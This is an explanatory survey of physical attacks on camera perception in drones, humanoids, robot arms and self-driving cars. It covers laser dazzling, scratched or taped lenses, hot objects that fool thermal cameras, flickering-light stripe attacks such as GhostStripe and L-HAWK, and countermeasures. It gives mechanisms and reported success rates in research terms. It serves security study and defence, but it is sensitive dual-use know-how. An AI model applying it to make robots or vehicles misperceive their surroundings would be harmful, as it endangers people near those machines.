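# Security of camera-based perception in drones, humanoids and other robots

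## How robots turn camera images into movement

Camera-based perception is how a robot uses images to estimate where it is, how it is moving and what is around it. Drones use it to hold position and avoid obstacles, and robot arms use it to find the objects they pick up. Humanoids, which are robots with roughly human bodies, use it to walk and handle things. Self-driving cars use it to follow lanes and stop for pedestrians. The images can be wrong because of ordinary conditions, such as low sun, or because somebody wants the robot to make a mistake. Planning and control rely on the perceived state of the world, so an error in perception may lead directly to unsafe movement, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies.

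Many of these machines share one basic design. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of literature review in computer security, compares self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. All three use the same modules: perception, localization (estimating the robot's own position), prediction of how other things will move, planning, and control. An image passes through a good deal of hardware before it reaches the perception module, and light can corrupt it on the way.

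### From the lens to a finished image

Light from the scene first passes through one or more lenses, which focus it onto the image sensor. Every later step depends on the light at each point on the sensor having come from one particular direction in the scene. A very bright source can interfere with this, because some of its light reflects and scatters inside the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor. This causes lens flare, which adds false shapes and haze to the image. Dirt and scratches on the front glass also scatter light.

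The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, called pixels, that collect electric charge as light falls on them. A pixel that has collected all the charge it can hold is saturated and records no further detail, so the sensor works only within a limited range of brightness. Pixels also cannot distinguish colours by themselves. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes the usual solution as a mosaic of colour filters over the pixels, most often in repeating blocks of one red, one blue and two green. Some sensors also respond to infrared light, so the camera may record a bright spot that a person standing beside the robot cannot see.

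A readout circuit then converts the charges into numbers. Many sensors use a rolling shutter, which captures the image row by row instead of all at once. This works properly only if the lighting stays steady from the first row to the last. Lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice can leave bands across the picture. Sensors for cars often have a wide brightness range, and some achieve it through temporal HDR fusion, which merges several exposures taken one after another. This method relies on the scene and its lighting staying the same between exposures.

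The raw readings go to the image signal processor, the hardware and software that turn them into a finished image. It is best known for filling in the colours that each pixel did not measure, using the readings of neighbouring pixels. This relies on a guess about how smoothly colour varies across the scene, and can introduce artefacts where the guess is wrong. The processor may also suppress noise, adjust tones, reduce the number of brightness levels, and crop or compress the picture. Much of this processing is specific to the manufacturer, which is one reason the same light can affect two cameras differently.

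Software also uses finished images to set the exposure and amplification of later frames. A light that appears in one frame can therefore alter the next ones, even in parts of the picture that the light never reached. In the manual for its X10 drone, the American manufacturer Skydio (2026) tells pilots not to light a launch site at night with vehicle headlights, because strong local light can cause the drone to misinterpret the ambient lighting and switch suddenly into Attitude Mode after launch. In this mode, the drone no longer holds its position and a pilot has to steer it.

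### From the image to distance, motion and objects

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions. Near objects shift more between the images than far ones, and this shift is called disparity. To calculate distance, each point in one image must have exactly one match in the other. Points on a chain-link fence have many equally good matches, while an evenly lit plain wall has hardly any points that can be matched. Reflections in a mirror can be matched, but the camera measures the reflected object as if it were behind the glass. Skydio lists all of these surfaces among the limitations of its smaller R10 drone.

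Distance estimates from a single camera are less reliable. One flat image is compatible with many three-dimensional scenes, so the software has to rely on regularities learned from examples. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the cues that such models use: object boundaries, shading, highlights, silhouettes and the place where an object meets the ground. The models process pixel values without information on whether a bright line came from the scene or from the lens, so they use a streak of flare beside a car as evidence about the car.

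Robots start with optical flow, the apparent movement of image points from one frame to the next, to estimate their motion. If the ground stays still, a robot can use its apparent movement to work out how the camera moved. But light projected onto the ground can move relative to it. A review by Zhang and colleagues describes attacks on downward-facing drone cameras in which projected patterns create false stationary features and the drone drifts, especially at low altitude or indoors. Many robots use visual-inertial odometry, which combines cameras with motion sensors. This limits the error unless both sources go wrong, but it also requires enough light and visible texture.

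Robots recognize objects mostly with neural networks trained on large sets of pictures. The networks' accuracy depends on new images resembling the training images in the ways that matter. An adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern computed to make a vision model err, exploits cases where they don't. Robot arms have a similar problem. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to pixels or to an object's shape reduced the quality and stability of a grasp.

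### From estimates to motors

A planner uses these estimates to choose a path, and controllers convert the path into motor commands. The planner relies on the estimates being accurate, and the controllers rely on them being recent. Some newer robots combine most of this process in one learned controller, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a robot may never calculate explicit distances or object positions, so engineers have fewer intermediate values to check.

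A camera error does not always reach the motors. Zhang and colleagues analysed 121 papers and drew graphs of the conditions under which a false sensor reading passes from one module to the next. In a robot with several sensors, the false reading has to dominate sensor fusion, the step that combines the sensors' readings into one estimate. To mislead an object tracker, it has to persist over several frames. Later modules can also make an error worse. In the paper's worked example, false readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, make a self-driving car detect a nonexistent vehicle ahead. Creating a false vehicle within 5 m, close enough to cause immediate hard braking, remains difficult against modern sensors. Creating one at medium range that appears to move is more feasible. The prediction module may then extrapolate its motion into the car's path, causing the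 car to brake.

This analysis gives good reason not to judge an attack by its effect on a single image. But it covers only robots with separate modules. Zhang and colleagues left out end-to-end driving and systems built on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), so their conditions may not hold for a humanoid with a learned controller.

Delay limits the time a robot has to catch an error. A robot moving at speed *v* travels a distance of *v* × *t* during the time *t* between image and reaction. At 10 m/s with a 100 ms delay, a drone travels 1 m before it responds. Its low-level controller keeps adjusting the motors during that time. Zhang and colleagues give 400 updates per second as an example rate for such a controller, which amounts to about 40 corrections in 100 ms, all made without a newer image.

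At full speed, the X10 can have little room to spare when stopping for an obstacle. Skydio gives an obstacle sensing range of 20 m, a top speed of 16 m/s with standard obstacle avoidance and a maximum tilt of 40°. A drone brakes by tilting, and in level flight a 40° tilt slows it by roughly 8.2 m/s². Stopping from 16 m/s then takes about 15.5 m (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). An assumed delay of 100 ms adds 1.6 m, for a total of about 17 m. That leaves 3 m, which the drone covers in less than a fifth of a second at full speed. This is a rough estimate, since air drag shortens the real distance and the time needed to tilt lengthens it, but it suggests that a very brief loss of correct images could matter if it came just as an obstacle entered the sensing range.

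### What different robots carry

A robot's ability to correct a false image with another sensor depends on which sensors it carries. Self-driving cars tend to have the most, and *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists cameras, LiDAR, radar, ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning and motion sensors. Small drones have much tighter limits. The X10's battery makes up about a third of its weight, and any added sensor shortens flight time. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that low-cost drones typically lack the redundant sensors that robust fusion would need. One exception among drones is the DJI Mavic 4 Pro, which supplements its cameras with LiDAR and infrared sensing, according to DIYPhotography's *DJI Mavic Pro 4 Announced*.

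Humanoid robots differ in their sensors. The American company Figure equips its Figure 03 with cameras that have a quarter of the latency of the previous generation, and puts an additional camera in each palm. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree combines a depth camera with LiDAR in its smaller G1. Weight and battery figures for the Figure 03 come from the technology sites The Decoder and Notebookcheck, and the G1's weight and running time come from Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025).

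| Robot | Cameras and other sensors | Weight and power | How close strangers can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Cameras, LiDAR, radar, ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning, motion sensors | Few limits on weight or power | The roadside while it drives; touching distance when parked |
| Drone: Skydio X10 | Six navigation cameras for visible light, satellite positioning, motion sensors; separate cameras for filming and inspection | 2.11 kg with battery; about 155 Wh; at most 40 minutes of flight | Usually several metres or more in flight; within reach at launch and landing |
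| Robot arm | Typically cameras above the work area or on the wrist, plus joint sensors | Usually a fixed base and mains power | Mostly staff in factories; patients or customers in healthcare and services |
| Camera-reliant humanoid: Figure 03 | Main cameras, palm cameras, touch sensors in the hands | 60 kg; 2.3 kWh; up to 5 hours | Arm's length in a home |
| Humanoid with LiDAR: Unitree G1 | Depth camera, 3D LiDAR, joint encoders, motion sensors | About 35 kg; about 2 hours | Arm's length in shared spaces |

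Having more cameras does not always make a robot safer. Each navigation camera on the X10 has a 200° diagonal field of view, which gives the drone complete coverage but also lets in light from almost any direction. The cameras on Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas sit mainly in the head, where the robot's body blocks less of the view, the company's head of industrial design explained in a webinar covered by Vision Systems Design's *Inside Atlas*. But when cameras sit close together and face the same way, one bright light may dazzle them all. The Figure 03's palm cameras look from a different place and can help when something blocks the main cameras, but only with objects near the hands.

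### Natural failures and attacks

A physical attack is deliberate interference through light, objects or other signals in the robot's surroundings, without breaking into its software. It may have the same optical effect as an accident. Skydio's documents describe saturation from sunlight through a window, banding from flickering lamps, and low sun that can temporarily blind the cameras, all of which can happen without an attacker.

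A fault that occurs by chance once in a thousand flights could occur on every flight an attacker targets, and at the worst moment. Safety statistics from normal operation are therefore weak evidence of security. Attacks are hard to detect because shadows, fog, rain and lens flare often look like the artefacts that defensive software searches for, which Sharifi and colleagues identify as a source of false alarms. This similarity means that engineers who make cameras more tolerant of bad weather and harsh light may also make them harder to attack. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on security and 35 on robustness and found that researchers in each field had worked with little awareness of the other.

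Attacks also differ in their effect on the robot. Blinding removes information, usually by saturating the sensor, and Kühr and colleagues class it as a denial of service. Deception leaves the robot with an image that looks usable but leads to a wrong distance, motion or object. Software can often recognize that the picture from a blinded camera is useless, and the robot can then change its behaviour. The R10, for example, switches to Attitude Mode when it loses reliable navigation, and may begin an emergency landing if the pilot gives no input. Deception provides no such obvious cue, but it generally requires more control over where the false light or pattern appears. The two can also occur together, for instance when a bright streak hides part of a vehicle and shifts its estimated distance.

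### Three places where interference enters

He et al. sort physical attacks on cameras by where the interference is. It can be in the scene, as with a patch on a sign, a poster on the road or an engineered shadow. It may then affect any robot that passes, and the attacker can be far away by that time. The interference can also be in the light on its way to the camera, from a laser, projector or other bright source. This lets the attacker control the timing but normally requires a device in the right place while the robot is operating.

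The third place is the camera's outer surface. An attack there stays with the machine wherever it goes, unlike a poster on a street. Researchers have long studied translucent stickers on lenses, and He and colleagues add a less conspicuous method, a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover. The scratch has little effect until a compact bright source, such as a headlight, shines through it and produces a streak. In tests on nuScenes, a public collection of driving images, the streaks made models that estimate distance place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they did without the streaks. Experiments with real scratched covers of acrylic and glass also produced substantial errors. The tests measured only perception, so they do not establish that a car would brake or crash.

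Some physical attacks fall outside this scheme. *SoK* (2026), a review of robots that run on foundation models, cites work that used sound to disturb a camera's stabilization hardware, which distorted the input to object detection without any false light.

Software intrusion is a separate problem, because an attacker who controls a robot's computer doesn't need to deceive its cameras. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that an attacker within wireless range of a Unitree G1 could take control of its computer. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat analysis of robots controlled by language models, describes an intermediate case in which a device on the cable between sensor and processor can replace frames after the camera has captured them. Encryption and secure updates help against intruders in the software but not against a false image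 that enters through the lens, since the robot's own camera produced it and every signature on it is valid.

### Threat models

Claims about attacks are hard to compare unless researchers state their threat model, meaning what they assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the scratched lens, the attacker wants a chosen object to appear nearer or farther than it is. In the threat model used by He and colleagues, the attacker can reach the unattended camera for about as long as a car is parked or in for service, and has no access afterwards. The attacker never touches the electronics or software, but knows the camera's approximate properties and the type of model behind it, and can test designs in advance on a substitute model.

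Researchers call an attacker white-box if they know the inner workings of the system they are attacking, and black-box if they don't. The scratched-lens attacker falls somewhere between the two. White-box tests are useful to developers because they come closer to the worst case, but they can overstate what a stranger could do to a commercial robot whose model is secret. Keeping the model secret may not protect the robot, though, because some attacks designed on one model also work on another.

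*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception. Twenty are white-box, and 15 are digital, meaning that the researchers changed pixel values directly instead of changing anything in front of a camera. Only six are both black-box and physical, the combination closest to what a stranger with no inside knowledge could do, and several of those six were evaluated in simulation. A digital attack shows that a model has a weakness, but only a test with a camera can show whether that weakness can be exploited through a real lens, sensor and image signal processor.

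## Strong light in the lens and on the sensor

Strong light spoils an image mainly by saturating pixels and causing lens flare. When He and colleagues tested scratched lenses, the detection software completely missed a car facing the cameras with its high beams on, whether the lens cover was clean or scratched.

### Saturation, glare and contrast

A pixel can hold only a few thousand electrons. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* lists capacities of 6,000 and 10,500 for the sensors in two test cameras. Once neighbouring pixels are full, a headlight and the bodywork around it merge into one white patch. A shorter exposure keeps the pixels from filling but darkens the whole picture, so a pedestrian in the shadows may disappear into the noise.

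Glare is the haze that scattered light lays over the rest of the picture. It lowers contrast, which measures how much a target stands out from its background:

C' = (Lt − Lb) / (Lb + Lv)

Here Lt is the brightness of the target, Lb of the background and Lv of the glare. If the target is 15, the background is 10 and there is no glare, the contrast is 5/10, or 0.5. With the same target and background, glare of 90 reduces the contrast to 5/100, or 0.05.

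Software can subtract an even haze to restore contrast, but it can't remove the noise the haze adds. Light arrives as separate photons, and their count varies randomly by an amount that grows with its square root. When the background rises from 10 to 100 units, the noise becomes about 3.2 times larger, while the target still differs from the background by only 5 units. If the camera also cuts its exposure to a tenth to avoid a washed-out picture, the ratio of the target's signal to the noise falls to a tenth of what it was without the haze.

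Some light bounces between glass surfaces on its way to the sensor and forms a displaced second image of the source, called a ghost. Software can mistake the edges of a ghost or streak for part of an object, whereas haze mostly hides objects.

### Infrared light and lasers

The silicon in ordinary camera sensors responds to wavelengths up to roughly 1,100 nanometres, while human vision fades out a little above 700. Most colour cameras therefore contain a filter that blocks infrared. Designers often leave it out of cameras for night work so that an infrared lamp can light the scene without visible glare, a use that *Infrared and Thermal Cameras* describes. Without the filter, however, an infrared source that people cannot see can dazzle the robot.

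A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, but a camera lens scatters part of it. The pattern on the sensor rarely matches the shape or size of the tiny spot that theory predicts, according to *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*. Among seven lenses in *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, one measure of scattering strength varies about ninetyfold. The same beam could therefore hide a small part of one robot's view and most of another's.

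Dazzling saturates pixels or makes charge spill into their neighbours, and the sensor recovers when the light stops. According to *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, dazzling requires a power density several orders of magnitude lower than permanent damage does. Dazzling is therefore the more realistic threat to most robots, leaving aside the difficulty of keeping a beam on a moving drone.

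The robot may still need time to recover. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that a camera's exposure control typically took 1 to 6 seconds to settle after bursts of light, and that a car could not detect objects in the meantime. A Skydio X10 flying at its top speed with obstacle avoidance would cover 16 to 96 m in that time. Newer cameras may settle faster, but even in one second the drone would cover most of its 20 m sensing range.

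Damage depends more on the intensity of the light than on its duration. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* reports that a fortyfold longer exposure lowered the damage threshold of one monochrome sensor by only about a third. The colour version of another sensor was damaged at roughly a tenth of the intensity that its monochrome version withstood, possibly because the colour filters are more delicate than the silicon. Damage usually leaves defects in the same place in every picture, so comparing images taken before and after an incident can help to distinguish damage from dazzling.

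### Emergency lights and object detectors

Ordinary lamps can also cause failures, even when much of the picture remains usable. An object detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the robot's software discards anything below a threshold. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect these scores. They filmed stationary cars with the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems: a Tesla Model 3, a second partly automated system from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five cheaper units from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran four widely used detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the footage.

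In the Tesla footage, the detectors scored the car above 0.9 while its emergency lights were off. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell in the same rhythm as the flashing, which is good evidence that the lights caused the changes. The scores of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN dipped below 0.4, and in one pair of frames SSD's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. Feldman and colleagues attribute the dips to flare that changed the car's colours and tones in the image. Three object trackers, which link detections from frame to frame, did not fill the gaps in detection.

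The size of the loss depended on the lamps and the surroundings. With a red-and-blue set, about 20% of Faster R-CNN's scores were below 0.4. With a blue set, the detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. The scores fluctuated more in darkness. In a series filmed with a phone from day into night, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in full darkness, which would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

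Feldman and colleagues began the study because of sixteen crashes in which a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit a parked emergency vehicle. They found that flashing lights can make common detectors miss a car in footage from a Tesla camera. They could not establish whether Tesla's own software missed the vehicles in those crashes, because they had no access to the software, the crash footage or the investigators' reports. They also could not explain why radar had not prevented the collisions, and they note that others had identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights. This makes it plausible that the lights contributed to the crashes, but doesn't show that they contributed to any particular one.

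Existing flare-removal software did little to help detection, even though it can make a picture look cleaner to a person. The best of the four methods tested gave Faster R-CNN an average confidence of 0.59 on real videos of emergency vehicles, compared with 0.63 on the untreated videos.

The team's remedy, Caracetamol, processes each frame twice. A neural network removes the flare, and a detector retrained on images with added emergency lights runs on the result. The original detector also runs on the unaltered frame, so the system keeps whatever it would have detected without the remedy. The system then merges the two sets of detections. The table compares the original detectors with the combination of flare removal and retraining.

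| Detector | Average confidence | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

At a threshold of 0.5 this is a large improvement for two of the three detectors. At 0.8 it helps only Faster R-CNN, and the other two would have to rely on the untouched frame. These measures don't include false alarms, so the retrained detectors might also report more cars that are not there. On a powerful desktop graphics card, flare removal and detection together took 26 ms per frame with YOLOv3 and 37 ms with Faster R-CNN. These times exclude the second detector, which a small drone's processor would also have to run.

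### Scratches and tape on the lens

An attacker can also prepare a camera so that ordinary light produces flare in a chosen place. In SLASH, the scratched-lens attack of He and colleagues, the flare is triggered by headlights on the vehicle that the camera is observing, or by sunlight glinting off that vehicle's body during the day. The lamps of the robot or car carrying the camera do not trigger it. The scratch determines the line along which a streak can appear, and the position of the headlight determines where on that line it lands, so the streak moves with the other vehicle.

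In simulation, random scratches changed the average distance estimates of three single-camera models by 0.6% to 7.8%, while designed scratches changed them by about 30% or more for each model in its most vulnerable condition. Ordinary wear is therefore a smaller problem, though an 8% error would matter to a robot that stops close to people. The designed scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on scenes and vehicles not used to design them. Software that detects whole vehicles in three dimensions was more resistant, with average shifts of at most 8.5%.

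The team then engraved real covers and had a car drive towards two fixed cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean one. The error was largest when the car was about 20 m away. In the worst case, the software placed it at about 26 m. With the car's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1% with one model and 1.6% with another, so the attack depended on the light. A second lens does not always prevent the error, since a scratched cover on one side of a stereo camera also created false depth.

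The attack works only within a certain range of distances and viewing angles, and it fails when many other lamps cover the target with streaks of their own. The tests did not include cameras behind a windscreen, where the distance to the glass differs and its curvature could change the streak. Many drones and humanoids have a cover directly in front of the lens, so they are closer to the test setup than a typical car is, although the cameras in the tests were stationary.

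Software offered little protection. By day, two flare-removal programs left 30% to 45% of the distance error. At night, they reduced a 23% error only to 21.5% and 19.6%, and one also erased real headlights. They raised processing time from about 15 ms per frame to 50 and 170 ms. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) failed once the researchers redesigned the scratch for the retrained model. The largest error at night was then 33.5%, compared with 32.4% before.

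Tape is a cruder way to alter a camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes a "Perspective-Shift Attack" in which researchers from Munich place a specific tape over a car's camera or LiDAR. As with a scratch, the attacker has to touch the vehicle. He et al. expect a routine inspection to expose an unfamiliar sticker on a lens, but Laskov doubts that many owners ever look. Both may be right, since a company that services its robots every day can catch things that a private owner would miss.

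### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off instead of the light they reflect, so they work in darkness and could back up a dazzled camera. But they have their own versions of glare and flare. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with a hot object. They tested three thermal cameras on a ground robot at up to 10 km/h and, for two of the weaknesses, on a car at 40 km/h.

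One weakness lies in equalization, the step that compresses thousands of raw heat values into 256 grey levels. In its simplest, linear form, apart from a constant, the step is:

grey level = 255 × (I − Imin) / (Imax − Imin)

I is the raw value of a pixel, and Imin and Imax are the lowest and highest values in the picture. If these are 6,000 and 8,500, a pedestrian with a value of 7,250 appears at grey level 128, in the middle of the range. If a hot object anywhere in the picture raises the maximum to 16,000, the pedestrian drops to level 32 and fades.

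Good thermal cameras use a more elaborate method that preserves contrast, but the method becomes linear in scenes with large temperature differences. At a mid-range camera setting, this would happen in 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public datasets. In the tests at 40 km/h, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera. With a camera that uses a different method, they missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78% of the images. The team began its outdoor tests with one camera set to behave linearly, so some of the results are close to a worst case.

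Calibration is another weak point of thermal cameras. Their sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera regularly estimates this drift and subtracts it. If a hot object is in view at the time, the estimate includes some of the object's heat, and subtracting it leaves a dark shape in the picture after the object has gone. The shape remains until a later calibration corrects it. During a 500 m drive at 40 km/h, the detectors reported a nonexistent pedestrian in at least 55% of images from the least affected camera and 92% from the most affected one. The false shape can last for minutes and stays in the picture as the robot moves, whereas an ordinary camera usually recovers from dazzling within seconds.

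The lens can also produce ghosts. These tend to take the shape of the lens opening in an ordinary camera, but in a thermal camera they keep the shape of the hot object, so an object shaped like a person can produce a ghost that looks like one. The ghosts had the least effect when the ground robot was moving. At 2.5 km/h, one detector reported a false pedestrian in 76% of images and the other two in fewer than 30%. The heat source had to be within about 2 m of the camera, though a larger one could work from farther away. These conditions are rare on a road but less rare for a slow robot in a building.

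Combining thermal and ordinary cameras did not solve the problem. In simulation, ghosts caused two models that use both kinds of image to report false pedestrians in up to 98% and 91% of cases, although the ordinary images were intact. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, describes the underlying risk that a false heat image can dominate the result if sensor fusion relies on thermal evidence alone at night or in glare. The University of Florida (2026) presents the findings as relevant to drones too. This is reasonable because drones share the camera technology, but the moving tests involved only the ground robot and the car.

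Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose changes to the image processing that add no weight. Their equalization ignores sudden spikes in the distribution of heat values. When a hot object was beside a standing pedestrian, it raised the average detection rate to between 96% and 100%. Their calibration pauses for pixels whose correction keeps rising. To suppress ghosts, their software darkens the point opposite any very hot source, where a ghost would appear. This removed every ghost in their tests, but it might also dim a real person standing there. The team tested these defences on its own original attacks, so the results may not hold against an attacker who knows how the defences work.

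### Filters, coatings, hoods and inspection

A plain grey filter dims the target, background and glare by the same factor, so the contrast formula gives the same result and the glare hides the target as much as before. The only benefit is that the pixels saturate at a higher light level. A filter that passes a quarter of the light lets the camera tolerate a source four times as bright, but it also cuts the signal-to-noise ratio at night by at least half, so it is poorly suited to a robot that works after dark.

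Filters that block particular wavelengths are more useful. An infrared filter weighs very little and stops invisible light from reaching the sensor, but it also makes the robot's own infrared lamps useless. Some robots could move the filter out of the way at night, but this requires a small mechanism and leaves the sensor without the filter's protection in the dark. Filters can also block the colour of a known laser, but they do nothing against a laser of another colour and little against headlights or the sun.

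More elaborate optics can dim only the affected part of the picture. Ritt and Eberle (2017), in *Evaluation of protection measures against laser dazzling for imaging sensors*, evaluated two sensors hardened against lasers, one of which used a spatial light modulator, which controls how much light passes at each point. They measured the remaining loss in several ways, including whether the orientation of small triangles in the picture could still be recognized. This triangle test is a better guide than the number of white pixels alone, because a small white spot over the wrong object can matter more than a large one over the sky. The additional optics and electronics such a sensor needs would be hard to fit into a 2 kg drone with six navigation cameras.

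Anti-reflection coatings cost the least. Uncoated glass reflects about 4% of the light at each surface, and light must reflect twice to form a ghost image, so the ghost gets 0.16% of the original light. A coating that cuts each reflection to 0.5% reduces this to 0.0025%, or 64 times less. It adds practically no weight and lets slightly more light through at night. But if a lamp is 100,000 times brighter than its surroundings, a sharply focused ghost could still be 2.5 times as bright as those surroundings. Coatings also don't prevent saturation or scattering from scratches and dirt.

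A hood blocks light from outside the field of view, such as sunlight from the side. It can't block the headlights of a vehicle that the camera needs to see. A hood weighs little, but a wide-angle camera has little room for one. A hood on the X10's 200° navigation cameras would cut off part of the view that the drone needs to avoid obstacles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues reject hoods for thermal cameras on autonomous vehicles for the same reason.

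Lens inspection takes staff time but adds no weight and does not reduce night vision. He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence against scratches probably has to check the optics themselves, and leave its design to future work. Their scratched covers had almost no effect without a bright lamp, so an ordinary test picture might easily not show the problem. A technician could instead shine a small bright lamp at each camera from several directions and compare the flare with pictures taken when the camera was new. Drone operators could add this check to their pre-flight routine, but a robot working unattended in a public place might go for days between inspections. Replaceable covers would make repairs cheap, although each cover adds two more surfaces that reflect light.

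## Light that changes while an image is being captured

Light that changes while a camera is capturing an image can spoil the image even if it is too weak to dazzle the sensor. Ordinary LED lamps often cause this problem. Dimmers commonly switch an LED on and off very quickly, and some lamps pulse with the mains current. People see a steady light because human vision can follow flicker only up to about 50 to 90 cycles per second. A camera can record the flicker because its exposures may be much shorter than one cycle of the lamp.

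### How flicker turns into stripes

With a rolling shutter, each row of pixels starts collecting light some microseconds after the previous row, a delay called the row time. Every row collects light for the same length of time, called the exposure time, and the camera then reads the rows out in the same order. If the row time is 15 microseconds, the last of 1,080 rows starts about 16 ms after the first. A lamp that pulses 100 times per second completes a cycle every 10 ms, or every 667 rows, so the picture contains about one and a half pairs of light and dark bands. The bands drift up or down from one frame to the next unless the lamp completes a whole number of cycles per frame.

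A single burst of light leaves a single stripe. For short exposures, its height is roughly:

rows = light duration / row time

At 15 microseconds per row, 1 ms of light covers about 67 rows. But the burst also reaches rows that started collecting light before it began, so Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, add the exposure time. Apart from rounding, their formula is:

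rows = (exposure time + light duration) / row time

The same burst then covers 73 rows with an exposure of 0.1 ms and 333 rows with an exposure of 4 ms. The formula closely matched the stripes the team measured on two cameras. Under this formula, even a very short flash leaves a stripe. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that any flash shorter than the row time affects the same number of rows, about 37 on the camera used there. Such flashes can disturb a camera while being too dim on average for a bystander to notice.

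A longer exposure makes the stripe taller but usually fainter, because the burst supplies a smaller share of the light each row collects. If the exposure lasts exactly one cycle of a flickering lamp, every row collects the same amount and the bands disappear.

Most cameras set the exposure time automatically by measuring the brightness of the scene, comparing it with a target, and adjusting the next exposures to correct the difference. If the light doubles, the exposure time drops by about half. A surveillance camera that Köhler and colleagues tested outdoors used exposures of about 0.2 ms under cloud and 0.03 ms in sunshine. In sunlight, the short exposure makes the stripes from a lamp sharp, but the lamp has little effect on the picture. In the dark, the lamp has more effect, but the longer exposure blurs the stripes.

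### Stripes as an attack

In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues lit objects with coloured LEDs that flickered too fast for people to see. They calculated the flicker so that the resulting stripes in the picture would make a neural network misclassify the object. The network classified a coffee mug as perfume, the label the team had chosen, in up to 84% of phone pictures taken from different positions. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second (4 ms) and became weaker in bright surroundings. Stripes cannot imitate every object, so the team had to choose wrong labels that stripes could produce. They showed that the attack worked only for still pictures of stationary objects.

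Köhler and colleagues shone a modulated light directly into seven rolling-shutter cameras, ranging from cheap home cameras to a phone, and produced stripes in the images from all of them. They could not synchronize the light with the cameras, so the stripes appeared at random heights. When they overlaid recorded stripes on driving and surveillance videos, this hid up to 90% of the objects from the SSD detector and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN.

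Longer exposures made this attack stronger within the range tested (0.03 to 0.2 ms), because the rows collected more of the added light. A longer exposure can therefore weaken a fine colour pattern on an object but strengthen a crude stripe from a light aimed at the lens. The stripes were also hard to detect. Köhler and colleagues compared consecutive frames with a standard measure of image similarity and set the alarm threshold so that normal video never triggered it. This method caught every blinding attack but, in the worst case, only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

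Movement makes a targeted attack harder because a traffic sign shifts and grows in the picture as a car approaches. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GhostStripe, a system that tracks the car and adjusts the light on the sign to keep the stripes in place. In its best run, the recognition software gave the same wrong answer in 94% of frames, though the attacker could not choose that answer. A second version let the attacker choose the answer and reached 97%, but it needed a sensor clipped to the power cable of the car's camera. Varying the car's speed between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference.

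GhostStripe also depends on short exposures, and the version in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer failed at every distance when the exposure was 1/250 of a second. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle because moving vehicles need short exposures to avoid motion blur. Fast drones need them for the same reason. The team did not test whether a car would act on the misread sign because it knew of no publicly available driving software that responds to signs it recognizes on the road.

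### L-HAWK and a patch that a laser activates

An ordinary adversarial patch affects every robot that passes it, so somebody is likely to notice. In *L-HAWK* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues presented a printed patch that has little effect until a laser aimed at one particular camera adds a coloured stripe to that camera's image. They calculated the patch and the stripe together. Depending on the patch, the stripe makes the detector miss a real object, report one that isn't there or misclassify an object.

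The paper's main result is a 91.9% success rate with the laser 50 m from the car. This is an average for hiding and creating objects, and excludes the third type of attack, which succeeded in 68.7% of frames. The car was moving at 5 km/h, the attacker knew the detector, and the rate counts only the best 50 consecutive frames from a video of about 300. For false objects, the average success rate fell from 83% in the best 50 frames to 44% in the best 150. Fifty frames last about 1.7 seconds, which may still be long enough to matter.

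Higher speeds made it harder to keep the laser on the camera. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding an object and from 85% to 52% for creating a false one. In the moving tests, patches that created false objects for two versions of YOLO never did so for Faster R-CNN.

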